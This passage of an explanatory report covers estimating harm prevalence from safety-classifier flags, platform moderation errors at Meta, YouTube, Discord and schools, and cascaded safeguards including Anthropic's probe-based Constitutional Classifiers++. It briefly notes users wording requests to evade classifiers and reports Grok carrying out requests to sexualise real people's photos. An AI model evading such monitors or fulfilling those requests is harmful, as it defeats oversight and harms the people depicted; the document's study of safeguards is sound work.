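| Prediction-powered inference | 3.8 million |
| PPI++ | 38,100 |
| Human labels alone, from a random sample | 38,400 |

PPI++ comes close to the human-only figure because it gives the judge's labels a weight of less than 1%. The other two methods give those labels full weight, so the judge's false flags add uncertainty to their estimates.

AI judges save more human work when the thing they measure is common. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with the running example's error rates would beat human-only labelling if more than about 1.2% of responses broke the rule. For a judge with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the rate would have to be between about 6% and 94%. Lee and colleagues also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers. None was accurate enough to beat human-only labelling there, though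 one of the weaker judges was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction despite its higher variance because, unlike prediction-powered inference, it still works when violations are more common in the human-labelled set than in the traffic. Suppose half the human-labelled exchanges are violations, as in a balanced test set. The judge would flag 48% of that set, two points below the true 50%, so prediction-powered inference would add two points to the 1.0094% flag rate and estimate a prevalence of about 3%, which is 300 times too high. A company can avoid this error by drawing the human-labelled sample at random from live traffic, but the sample will then contain very few violations.

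The Rogan–Gladen correction instead assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. This is doubtful for harm classifiers, because hard negatives and unfamiliar subjects can change the false-positive rate severalfold.

It can also fail badly when developers use one set of error rates to compare two models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges mark two models' answers to biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The table shows the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge.

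| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 over Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---:|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 points |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 points |
| True difference | +4.8 points |

The correction made the comparison worse because the judge marked Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma's. PPI++ ranked the right model first but overstated its lead threefold.

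Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one, and a low value means that the correction will magnify errors. In the biology test, J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. When violations are rare, though, a high J is not enough. The classifier in the running example has a J of 0.94, but the correction still fails because the prevalence is so small compared with any realistic uncertainty about the false-positive rate.

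### Random samples and stratified samples

The most direct way to measure prevalence is for people to read a random sample of all exchanges, flagged or not. This estimate doesn't use the classifier's flags, so it needs no correction for the classifier's errors. But a sample of 38,400 exchanges would contain only about four violations, and estimating the prevalence to within half its value would require labeling about 154,000.

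Stratified sampling reduces this work by using the classifier to decide where people should look. The company divides its traffic into groups, or strata, by classifier score. Reviewers label a random sample from each group, covering a larger fraction of the high-scoring ones. The company then averages the groups' violation rates, weighting each group by its share of the traffic so that the heavier sampling doesn't skew the result.

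*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes the method for estimating how many violations platforms miss. A bad classifier cannot bias this estimate because, as the paper points out, a human makes the final decision on every sampled item. Poor scores only make the estimate less precise for the same number of labels.

In the running example, sampling separately from just two groups, flagged and unflagged exchanges, could in theory match the average precision of a simple random sample with about a tenth as many labels. The best split would take about 30% of the sample from flagged exchanges, which are only 1% of the traffic. But the unflagged part of a sample that small would usually contain no violations, so the estimate would leave out those the classifier missed.

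Dobi and colleagues extend this idea at Pinterest. Each item's chance of selection depends on how many people saw it and on its risk score, and the estimate gives less weight to items that were more likely to be picked. For the same number of labels, the sample contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as one drawn by views alone.

In a simulation, using the risk score to choose which items to sample narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, but relying on the score too heavily widened it. Raising the score to the fourth power, which concentrated the sample on the most suspicious items, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score. Low-scoring items then entered the sample so rarely that each one represented a huge amount of traffic, and a few of them could dominate the result. Outdated risk scores did less damage, widening the interval by up to 63% but leaving the average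 estimate within 0.3% of the true value.

Pinterest's daily samples range from 10,000 to 100,000 labels, depending on the policy. With samples of this size, Dobi and colleagues can typically detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence. Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence figures confidential, so it is unclear how well the system would work for violations as rare as one in 10,000.

### What Meta and YouTube measure

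Large platforms have used this kind of sampling for years. Meta defines prevalence as the estimated share of views on Facebook or Instagram that were of violating content. A post that a million people see therefore counts a million times as much as one that a single person sees. Content that Meta removes before anyone sees it does not count, so the metric measures the views of violating content that enforcement failed to prevent.

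According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07–0.08% of Facebook views in the second quarter of 2026. Violent and graphic content made up 0.20–0.21%, up from 0.15–0.16% two quarters earlier. Meta attributes the increase to real-world events.

For rarer violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit on prevalence, because its samples contain too few examples for a precise estimate. Meta illustrates this with a limit of 0.04% for terrorist propaganda, which is four times the prevalence in the running example, but the true figure could be anywhere below that. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) proposes a way to calculate such a limit from classifier scores and a small labelled sample. The limit is the lowest value for which there is at least a 97.5% probability that the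 true prevalence is at or below it.

YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules, excluding spam. Google commissioned Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to assess it. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) describes five sampling strata, four based on classifier scores and one for videos without a score. Reviewers label thousands of sampled views a day, and YouTube adjusts each stratum's sample size using results from the previous 90 days. The rate was between 0.17% and 0.20% in every quarter from early 2020 to early 2021.

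Barnett tested the method on an imaginary population in which 0.2% of views were of violating videos:

| Stratum | Share of views | Violating views | Views sampled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.50% | 828 |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1.0% | 584 |
| High risk | 1% | 5.0% | 256 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 |

With these 4,000 views, the estimate's standard deviation is 0.054 percentage points, compared with about 0.071 for a simple random sample of the same size. Splitting the scored videos into eight strata instead of four reduced it only to 0.052. One day's estimate would still have a margin of error larger than half the rate. YouTube gets its published margin of 0.01 points by combining a whole quarter's samples.

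Barnett concluded that the method was statistically sound, but he did not have access to YouTube's underlying data and did not evaluate how accurate its reviewers were.

Policy changes can also affect these metrics. Google's *Transparency Report* says that the violative view rate will rise if YouTube's rules expand to cover new types of content. In 2025, stricter rules on online gambling caused a slight increase, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

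### Errors in the reference labels

All these methods treat human verdicts as the truth, but reviewers also make mistakes, so the flag-rate formula applies to them too. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of violations and wrongly label one in 10,000 harmless exchanges as a violation. The prevalence estimated from a random sample would then be 0.0195%, almost twice the true 0.01%, and a larger sample would not fix the error.

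Meta has had trouble labelling its samples consistently. In the third quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and of violent content rose on both Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes this largely to changes in reviewers' training and workflow that affected how they labelled the samples. In the next quarter, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also attributes to changes in training and review.

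The published ranges cover only sampling uncertainty, so they did not account for this. The new labels may well have been more accurate, in which case the earlier figures were too low. But anyone who saw only the graph would have thought that Instagram users were seeing much more nudity.

Labels may also have affected a more recent improvement. Nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits language models that helped it close gaps in enforcement, but it had said in March that its next reports would also use AI tools to measure prevalence. Some of the fall could therefore come from the change in measurement, and readers can't tell how much from the published figures.

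Dobi and colleagues measured single reviewers' errors against the verdicts of policy experts. A majority vote of three reviewers had a false-positive rate 1.9 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's in one policy area and 1.3 points lower in another. In the first area, some language models had false-positive rates 2.7 points below the single reviewer's, so the single reviewer's rate must have been at least 2.7%. The test items were probably harder than ordinary content, so reviewers should make fewer mistakes on a random sample.

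Pinterest is suspicious of sudden rises in measured prevalence, because labelling errors tend to push the figure up when violations are rare. Its staff rerun the labelling on the same sampled items, and experts check the ones that affect the estimate most. The false positives usually turn out to be borderline rather than entirely innocent, so even an inflated figure may mean that users are seeing more unpleasant material.

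### Auditing the flags

A company can estimate the PPV by having reviewers read a random sample of flags and taking the share they confirm. Multiplying that share by the total number of flags gives an estimate of the violations caught. In the running example, that is 0.94% of 100,940 flags, or about 950 violations a day.

An audit can reveal changes that barely affect the flag rate. If violations doubled, the flag rate would rise by less than 1% of its value, but the PPV would go from 0.94% to 1.86%. Reviewers reading 3,000 flags would find about 28 violations before the change and 56 after it.

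Smaller audits are much less informative. A sample of 100 flags has a 39% chance of containing no violations. If a sample of 1,000 contained nine violations, the PPV could plausibly be from 0.4% to 1.7%.

Small samples also distort the ranking when a company ranks several classifiers by their audited PPV, because those with the fewest audited flags will tend to come out at the top or bottom by luck. Flater describes a spam filter that had the same problem with rare words. It gave a 99% "spamminess" score to a word that had appeared only once, in a spam message, and a handful of such words could outweigh much better evidence.

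Reviewers' mistakes also distort audits. Suppose reviewers confirm 95% of the flagged violations but also wrongly confirm 1% of the flagged harmless exchanges. In a full day's flags, they would confirm about 902 of the 950 violations and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless exchanges. The apparent PPV would be 1.9%, twice the true figure, and more than half of the exchanges confirmed as violations would be harmless.

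To limit such mistakes, Meta sometimes has two people review a sample and a third break ties. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes the same procedure for auditing content the company has already acted on. In the running example, if each reviewer had the error rates above and made mistakes independently, this procedure would lower the apparent PPV to 0.96%, very close to the true value. But reviewers are likely to make the same mistakes on borderline cases, and many flagged exchanges are borderline.

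Reviewers can also copy the classifier's mistakes if they see its verdict first. The audit of recommendation models had this weakness because the labelling form showed the judge's answer. Lambros and Wilson (2026) avoided it in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. They had three language models sort 6,639 reports of AI security incidents into categories, and a reviewer judged a sample from the text alone before seeing the models' votes.

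The PPV ranged from 93% in two categories to 13% in another, so the raw counts were a poor guide to which incidents were most common. Lambros and Wilson corrected each count for the estimated PPV and sensitivity. For one category, they had only a single check of the PPV, and their estimate ranged from 3% to 78%. A company with a classifier for each policy should likewise audit each one separately.

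Even a perfect audit of flags covers only the violations the classifier caught. If the number caught falls from 950 a day to 500, there may be fewer violations, or users may have learned to word their requests so that the classifier misses them. To tell which, someone has to look at exchanges the classifier did not flag.

### Looking for missed violations

The 50 violations the classifier misses each day are about one in every 198,000 unflagged exchanges. If reviewers read 10,000 of these exchanges at random, there is a 95% chance they will find no violations.

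By the rule of three, finding no violations in a sample of 10,000 unflagged exchanges means only that the rate of missed violations is probably below 0.03%. At that rate, the classifier would miss almost 3,000 violations a day and catch 24% of the total. Reviewers therefore could not use the audit to distinguish a classifier that catches a quarter of all violations from one that catches them all. They would have to read about 593,000 unflagged exchanges to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed violation.

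Reading the unflagged exchanges with the highest scores would be more productive. Suppose 40 of the 50 missed violations were among the 100,000 exchanges that scored just below the threshold. A random sample of 10,000 from that group would contain about four of them. The company could also lower the threshold for a small random share of its traffic and audit the extra flags without acting on them.

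These methods find violations that the classifier almost caught. They are much less likely to find a request in a language the classifier handles badly, or one that a user has disguised so well that it scores close to zero. Testers can write such requests themselves and count how many the classifier catches, but they can only test the disguises they think of.

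## What happened when platforms acted on automated flags

Social networks, email providers and schools have for years acted on automated flags by deleting posts, closing accounts and reporting people to the police, so a wrong flag can do more than distort a graph on a dashboard. Some have disclosed how often their flags were right, and the rates vary widely. About nine in ten of Meta's removals are correct, while staff in one American school district found that almost two-thirds of the alerts about their students were nothing to worry about.

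### Meta's removals

In January 2025, Meta admitted that one or two of every ten items it removed may not have broken its rules. It was removing millions of items a day, and the estimate excluded removals aimed at large spam attacks. The company promised to focus automated removal on serious violations and to require a higher level of confidence before its systems removed anything.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) announced that mistakes in the United States had fallen by half. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that Meta did not explain how it calculated this. Facebook removed 366 million items of spam in early 2025, down from 730 million at the end of 2024, although there may have been less spam to remove. Violent content and harassment became somewhat more common.

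Meta later began publishing the precision (PPV) of its removals worldwide. It reported more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram for the third quarter of 2025, and averages of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026. These figures cover decisions by human reviewers as well as automated systems, so the PPV of the classifiers alone could be lower.

Even at this precision, Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and more than 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to Nightingale in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*. Together that is about 570,000 a day.

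### High precision at low prevalence

Meta's results show that most flags can be correct even when violations are rare. People produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in that quarter, and Meta removed less than 1% of them. If "hundreds of billions" means at least 200 billion, the 53 million false positives were at most about 0.026% of all content. At the 1% false-positive rate in the running example, a classifier would have wrongly removed about 2 billion pieces.

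Violations were also more common on Meta's platforms than in the running example. The published precision implies that Meta correctly removed more than 430 million pieces of content in the quarter, or about 0.2% of 200 billion, not counting violations it missed. If only one item in 10,000 were a violation, a system with 95% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.026% would have a precision of about 26%. An AI company therefore cannot assume that Meta's methods would give it 90% precision.

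How many violations a higher threshold misses depends on how the classifier's scores are distributed. Suppose that in the running example the scores of violations and of harmless exchanges follow two bell curves of the same width. For the classifier to have 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the centres of the curves must be about four standard deviations apart. The table shows the effect of raising the threshold.

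| PPV | Share of violations caught | True flags a day | False flags a day |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.94% | 95% | 950 | 99,990 |
| 10% | 78% | 780 | 7,040 |
| 50% | 54% | 540 | 540 |
| 90% | 30% | 300 | 33 |

Raising the PPV from 0.94% to 50% eliminates more than 99,000 false flags but also loses 410 of the 950 violations the company was catching. At a PPV of 90%, the company misses 70% of violations. A real classifier would probably do worse, because hard negatives produce more very high scores than a bell curve would.

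Whether the company should accept those misses depends partly on who else might notice the violation. Other users can report an abusive post that Meta's systems leave up, but nobody else sees a private request to an AI assistant for help with a weapon.

### Scanning private messages in Europe

In the European Union, some email and messaging companies scan private messages for much rarer violations, such as images of child sexual abuse and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes. EU privacy law would normally forbid this, so the companies rely on a temporary exemption that allows scanning without requiring it. When they find something, they report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States, which passes reports to police in other countries. The companies may also suspend the account.

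The European Commission's *Bericht der Kommission an das Europäische Parlament und den Rat* (2025) gives the companies' results for 2023 and 2024. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified more than 26,000 as abuse material, or about one in 370,000. LinkedIn processed more than 22 million images and 2 million videos from the EU that year and found one such image.

The classifier in the running example would be unusable for this task because it would wrongly flag about 96 million of Microsoft's 9.6 billion items. Even if all 26,000 of Microsoft's identifications were wrong, its final false-positive rate would be about one in 370,000.

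### Why matching known files is different

Such low rates are possible because much of this scanning uses hash-matching tools, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which check whether a file's fingerprint matches that of a known abuse image. They do not judge what the image shows. A classifier might wrongly flag a parent's photo of a child in the bath because it resembles a violation, but the photo's fingerprint is very unlikely to match one on the list of known images. Hard negatives like this photo cause many of a classifier's false alarms but very few in hash matching.

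Suppose a matching tool detects 90% of copies of listed images and wrongly matches one in a billion other files. Its likelihood ratio is 900 million, compared with 95 for the classifier in the running example. It would make about ten false matches in 9.6 billion files, so with 26,000 true matches its PPV would be over 99.9%.

Matching can still go wrong. If someone adds a harmless picture to the list by mistake, the tool will flag every copy of it. Some fingerprints also still match after an image is resized or slightly edited, which helps catch altered copies but makes accidental matches more likely. The main limitation is that matching cannot find new images or recognise grooming, which takes place in conversation.

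Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, suspended 7,720 accounts in the EU in 2023 for child sexual abuse or exploitation, according to the Commission. Only two had shared known material, while 938 had shared new material and 6,780 had groomed or sexually exploited a child. Matching files against known material can miss these other cases. Finding them takes a classifier, a user complaint or a person reading the messages.

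NCMEC received 106,069 reports of grooming across the EU in 2024, up from 7,691 in 2022. Over the same period, the number of images, videos and other files in its EU reports fell from 5.24 million to 2.65 million. A growing share of the reports therefore concerns grooming, which matching cannot detect, although it is unclear how many of these reports began with an automated flag.

Appeals give some idea of the mistakes. Meta identified 3.6 million items linked to EU users as abuse material in 2023. Users appealed its action on about 254,500 of them, and Meta reversed about 11,600 of those decisions, or 4.6%. In 2024, it reversed about 1,800 of 76,900 appealed decisions, or 2.3%. Yubo restored about 50 accounts after 1,159 complaints in 2023. These reversals probably undercount the mistakes, because some people who lose an account never appeal, perhaps especially when the accusation is this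 serious.

### "Not criminal" does not mean "wrongly flagged"

German police figures seem much worse. The Bundesministerium des Innern's *Sexueller Missbrauch von Kindern* (2025) states that the Bundeskriminalamt (BKA), Germany's federal criminal police, received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024. Of these, 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law and 99,375, or 48%, were not.

The 48% figure is not the error rate of the companies' software, because the police and the companies applied different standards. The police assessed whether the material suggested a crime in Germany, while an American company decides what to report under American law and its own rules. A classifier can correctly flag an image that breaks those rules but is legal in Germany. The reports also include cases that users or staff noticed without a classifier.

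The police figures could also make the software look better than it is. Police never see the false flags that a company's reviewers reject, because the company does not report them. The PPV of the original flags could therefore be higher or lower than 52%.

The BKA passed cases from these reports to state authorities about 16,000 times, an even smaller number, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. More than 16,000 reports may have been right, since several reports can concern the same suspect and some may contain too little information to trace anyone.

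Even a correct report can have consequences that few people would want. The interior ministry notes that almost half the suspects in German cases involving sexual images of teenagers were minors themselves. Many had filmed themselves or forwarded pictures to people their own age without realising that this might be a crime.

The police still want the reports. In the BKA's *Keine Entwarnung*, the agency's president, Holger Münch, said that NCMEC had sent more than 100,000 criminally relevant reports in 2025 and that the lapse of the EU exemption in April 2026 had left a gap in detection. Patrick Breyer, a prominent campaigner against the scanning, argues in his *Chat control evaluation report* that the Commission has not linked it to convictions and lacks the data to judge whether it is proportionate. The Commission acknowledges that the companies supply different kinds of information that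 are hard to compare. The number of relevant reports is good evidence that the system finds crimes, but it doesn't show whether this justifies scanning everyone's messages.

### The law in 2026

EU ministers restored the exemption in July 2026, about three months after it lapsed. It now runs until 3 April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection*.

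News reports disagree about whether a person must check every case before a company reports it. bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* suggests that they must. Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* is more precise, saying that the explicit duty covers new material and possible grooming, but not every match. That distinction makes sense because a classifier's flag on a new image is much more likely to be wrong than a match with a known one.

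The same distinction matters in the talks on a permanent law. In June, the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament disagreed over whether companies could voluntarily scan all users or would have to scan only suspects, according to *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026). By the start of December, negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) lists open questions, including whether voluntary scanning may cover new material and grooming, and whether a judge must approve detection. The next round of talks is due on 8 December.

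### Monitoring software in schools

Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to monitor what students write on school accounts and devices. The software looks for signs that students might hurt themselves or others, and can alert school staff and the police. The companies keep their false alarm rates private, so the public knows them only where a district has kept its own records.

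One such district, Lawrence, Kansas, received more than 1,200 Gaggle alerts in ten months, according to an Associated Press analysis of district records (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*). School officials judged almost two-thirds of the alerts to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework. One student said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health".

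Gaggle also flagged a photography class's pictures as nudity and automatically deleted them from the students' online storage. The school called the students to the principal's office, where some of them used backup copies to show that the pictures were harmless. Proving this would have been much harder without the backups, because the software had deleted the flagged pictures. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

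A PPV of about a third is far higher than the 0.94% in the running example. It is also higher than that of the district's previous system, which searched for keywords. Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students' computer use* reports that the old system had produced 546,572 detections since Gaggle's launch in the district, most of them false because the system could not take context into account.

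The PPV depends on what counts as a correct alert, though. About 400 of the Lawrence alerts concerned something that officials thought deserved attention, but they credited Gaggle with detecting only dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. The PPV would be much lower if only those threats counted. A school can reasonably use the broader definition if it responds by offering a worried student a talk with a counsellor, but it needs something closer to the narrower one if it calls the police.

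In August 2023, police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old girl over a message on a school account that Gaggle monitored. Her friends had teased her about her tan by calling her Mexican, and when one asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans. Her mother says the girl was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

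The message did contain the violent words that the software detected. But a recent Tennessee law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which left little opportunity to consider the context first. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the software as intended and that he wished the school had treated the message as a "teachable moment".

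In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led the authorities to send children to hospital for compulsory mental health assessments 72 times. Some of those children may have been in real danger, but the figures do not show how many. An attorney at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, told Lurye that many children remember these assessments as traumatic.

In a school district in Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students, or about 10% of those enrolled, within a year, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. If two-thirds of them had done nothing worrying, as in Lawrence, about one in 15 of the district's students faced a false alarm. One false alarm was about a girl's short story that contained a mildly violent scene. She thought the response was "a bit much" but was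 glad that the school was being careful. A counsellor at another school said that alerts gave her a chance to get to know students she had not met.

The Lawrence school district let its Gaggle contract end in the summer of 2025, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*. Current and former students are suing the district, saying the monitoring was unconstitutional. The district denies violating their rights.

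### Discord's wrongful bans

In July 2026, the chat platform Discord admitted that it had wrongly banned more than 8,000 accounts since May. Users had complained of being banned for posting pictures of chessboards, spreadsheets and other grids. But Discord's chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, said that only about 200 of those affected had posted grid-like pictures, while about 8,000 had posted other harmless images, according to The Verge's *Discord accidentally banned over 8,000 people for posting grids*.

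According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585*, a flagged image on Discord should have led only to a temporary upload restriction. A bug turned these restrictions into bans and prevented cleared accounts from being restored automatically. The OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026) says, in an AI-generated summary, that the bans bypassed human review. For users, skipping the review had much the same effect as clearing an account without lifting its ban.

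The classifier may have been no less accurate than before the bug. Some false flags were inevitable, and Discord had planned for them by making the first penalty mild and reversible. Users suffered because that protection failed, and better data on the classifier's accuracy would not have revealed the problem in advance.

The bans were also hard to see in the totals. Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, according to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*, so the bug affected about one in 25,000 of them. It added roughly 130 wrongful bans a day over two months. A sudden rise in successful appeals might have revealed the problem sooner, if appeals did not depend on the same broken process. Discord has since restored all the accounts.

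A bug in late 2025 more than doubled Meta's false positives for what the company calls "a very brief period". Meta has not published how many people the bug affected.

### Are language models precise enough?

Some people in the industry believe language models can now solve much of this problem. Older classifiers learn from thousands of labelled examples, so a company that changes its policy has to collect new labels and retrain. A language model can instead read the policy and apply it directly. Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, argues that platforms can therefore target a specific harm without blocking much harmless material, and that those that fail to do so have chosen not to.

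Willner's main example is a classifier that detects requests to undress or sexualise real people in photos. xAI's chatbot Grok had been carrying out such requests on a large scale. Willner built the classifier in about an hour with a tool from Zentropi, a company he co-founded. He says it recognises euphemisms and requests in several languages, but ignores requests to create new pictures of fictional characters.

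Willner has a commercial interest in this claim because Zentropi develops such classifiers. He tested the classifier on examples from the social network X but not on a second dataset, where he expects it would be somewhat less accurate. He also acknowledges that evaluation is difficult, that performance across languages is hard to confirm, and that the method suits only policies clear enough for people to agree on. Zentropi has released the underlying model, so others can test it.

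Meta makes similar claims. It says that in one test, language models detected fake celebrity accounts better than its existing automation and human reviewers. TechCrunch's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems* reports that in early tests the company's new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human review teams and cut error rates by more than 60%. Meta also has an interest in favorable results, because it plans to rely less on the outside companies that supply its reviewers.

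In Meta's overall figures, the share of Instagram removals that were wrong fell from as much as 13% in the third quarter of 2025 to about 8% in mid-2026, while the share on Facebook hardly changed. Meta was introducing language models during this period, but it was also working to extend the precision measurement to more of its enforcement, so the models may not explain the whole change on Instagram.

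A 60% cut in errors is valuable when precision is already around 90%, but it helps much less when violations are very rare. In the running example, it would lower the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.4%, which would raise the PPV only from 0.94% to 2.3%. The false-positive rate would have to fall by about 99% for half the flags to be right. Some language-model classifiers may achieve that for clearly defined harms, but neither Willner nor Meta has published a false-positive rate on ordinary traffic that would show it.

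Willner's classifier also has an easier task than one that screens every conversation, because it only needs to check requests to edit photos of real people. If one in ten of those were requests to undress someone, 91% of the flags would be correct even with the running example's error rates, compared with 0.94% across all traffic. Much of the precision Willner describes could therefore come from choosing where to run a classifier, which a company can do with older models too.

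## Second checks by models and human reviewers

Before acting on a classifier's flag, a company can have another classifier or a human reviewer check the flagged exchange, much as doctors follow up a suspicious mammogram with other tests. Engineers call a sequence of classifiers a cascade if each one checks only what the previous one flagged.

In the running example, the classifier flags 950 violations and 99,990 harmless exchanges a day. Suppose a second classifier checks all of these flags, confirming 90% of the true ones and wrongly confirming 1% of the false ones. That leaves 855 true flags and about 1,000 false ones, so the PPV rises from 0.94% to 46%. The second classifier's likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 1%, or 90. Multiplying that by the first classifier's likelihood ratio of 95 gives a combined ratio of 8,550, a little short of the 9,999 needed for half the flags to be right.

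The second classifier also rejects 95 real violations, so the company now misses 145 a day instead of 50. After a third check with the same error rates, almost every remaining flag would be correct, but the company would miss another 86 violations a day.

| Checks | True flags a day | False flags a day | PPV | Share of violations caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One classifier | 950 | 99,990 | 0.94% | 95% |
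| Two classifiers | 855 | 1,000 | 46% | 85.5% |
| Three classifiers | 770 | 10 | 98.7% | 77% |

Raising the first classifier's threshold instead would miss far more violations. On the bell curves used earlier, a threshold strict enough for a PPV of 50% caught only 54% of violations. Two classifiers get close to that PPV and still catch 85.5%, because the second adds information that the first one's score lacks.

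A false flag at the first stage only leads to another check, so a company can set a lower threshold there. With the same bell curves, a threshold that caught 99% of violations would also send 5% of harmless exchanges to the second stage, or about half a million a day. The second classifier would then flag 891 violations instead of 855, but it would also flag 5,000 harmless exchanges instead of 1,000, and the PPV would fall to 15%. The company would need a better second stage to loosen the first without adding so many false flags.

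### When both checks make the same mistakes

The PPV of 46% depends on the second classifier wrongly confirming only 1% of the false flags. Its developers might get that figure by testing it on ordinary harmless exchanges, but in use it has to judge harmless exchanges that the first classifier has already flagged. Whatever made those look suspicious, such as the name of a poison, may well lead the second classifier to flag them too.

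As in medicine, multiplying likelihood ratios measured in separate tests works only if the errors are independent given the truth. Among harmless exchanges, and also among violations, the second classifier must be no more likely to flag those the first one flagged than those it passed.

Two classifiers can fail this condition just because both make more mistakes on the same subjects. In an earlier example, 2% of harmless exchanges were close to the policy. The first classifier wrongly flagged 25.5% of those and 0.5% of everyday exchanges, which comes to 1% of harmless exchanges overall. Suppose the second classifier has the same rates, and that within each kind of exchange the two make their mistakes independently.

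About 49,000 of the first classifier's false flags are on everyday exchanges, and the second classifier confirms about 245 of them. The other 51,000 are on exchanges close to the policy, and it confirms about 13,000 of those. The second classifier therefore keeps 13% of the false flags rather than 1%. If it still confirms 90% of the true flags, the PPV is 6.1%.

If the two classifiers shared more mistakes, so that the second kept 20% of the false flags, about 20,000 would remain each day and the PPV would be even lower, at 4.1%. Running the same classifier twice on the same text would usually remove none of the false flags.

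Developers can account for mistakes the two classifiers share by testing the second classifier on the first one's flags. They divide the share of true flags it confirms by the share of false flags it confirms, then multiply the result by the first classifier's likelihood ratio to get the likelihood ratio for both checks together.

A poor second check also throws away true flags. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested cascades on requests that combine a picture with a question. A simple detector screened every request using the model's internal signals, and the model then reread the flagged ones alongside a written safety policy. The table gives the results for SmolVLM2, a small open model, on two benchmarks.

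| Benchmark | Check | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| MSSBench | Detector alone | 40.3% | 6.7% |
| MSSBench | Detector, then policy check | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| VSCBench | Detector alone | 34.9% | 2.4% |
| VSCBench | Detector, then policy check | 4.2% | 0.0% |

The policy check was the weaker of the two. On its own, it caught only 26.0% of the harmful requests in MSSBench and 10.1% of those in VSCBench, so it was likely to reject many of the detector's correct flags. The false-positive rates of zero are also uncertain, because the harmless test sets probably held only about 300 items each. By the rule of three, the true rates could be as high as 1%.

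### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes the successor to Anthropic's 2025 safeguards against requests for help with weapons. The researchers replaced the 2025 system's separate classifiers for prompts and answers with a single classifier that reads both together. It protected better but needed about 50% more computing power.

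To reduce computation, the researchers first put a smaller classifier in front, which passed about 10% of traffic to the larger one. In the final version, they replaced the smaller classifier with a probe, a simple formula that turns a language model's activations into a score. Activations are numbers the model already computes internally as it reads and writes, so a probe adds almost no computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on one open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token, or fragment of text, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

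The probe scores every exchange as the model writes its answer. The researchers trained it on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would be less likely to trigger a false flag. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, based on the Claude Haiku 4.5 model, scores the exchange too. The system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. A very high score from the probe can therefore outweigh a somewhat low one from the classifier, which could not happen if both had to flag the exchange separately.

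Anthropic tried the system in a shadow deployment on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic during December 2025. In a shadow deployment, a new system usually scores real traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of traffic, which is fewer than one in a hundred escalations.

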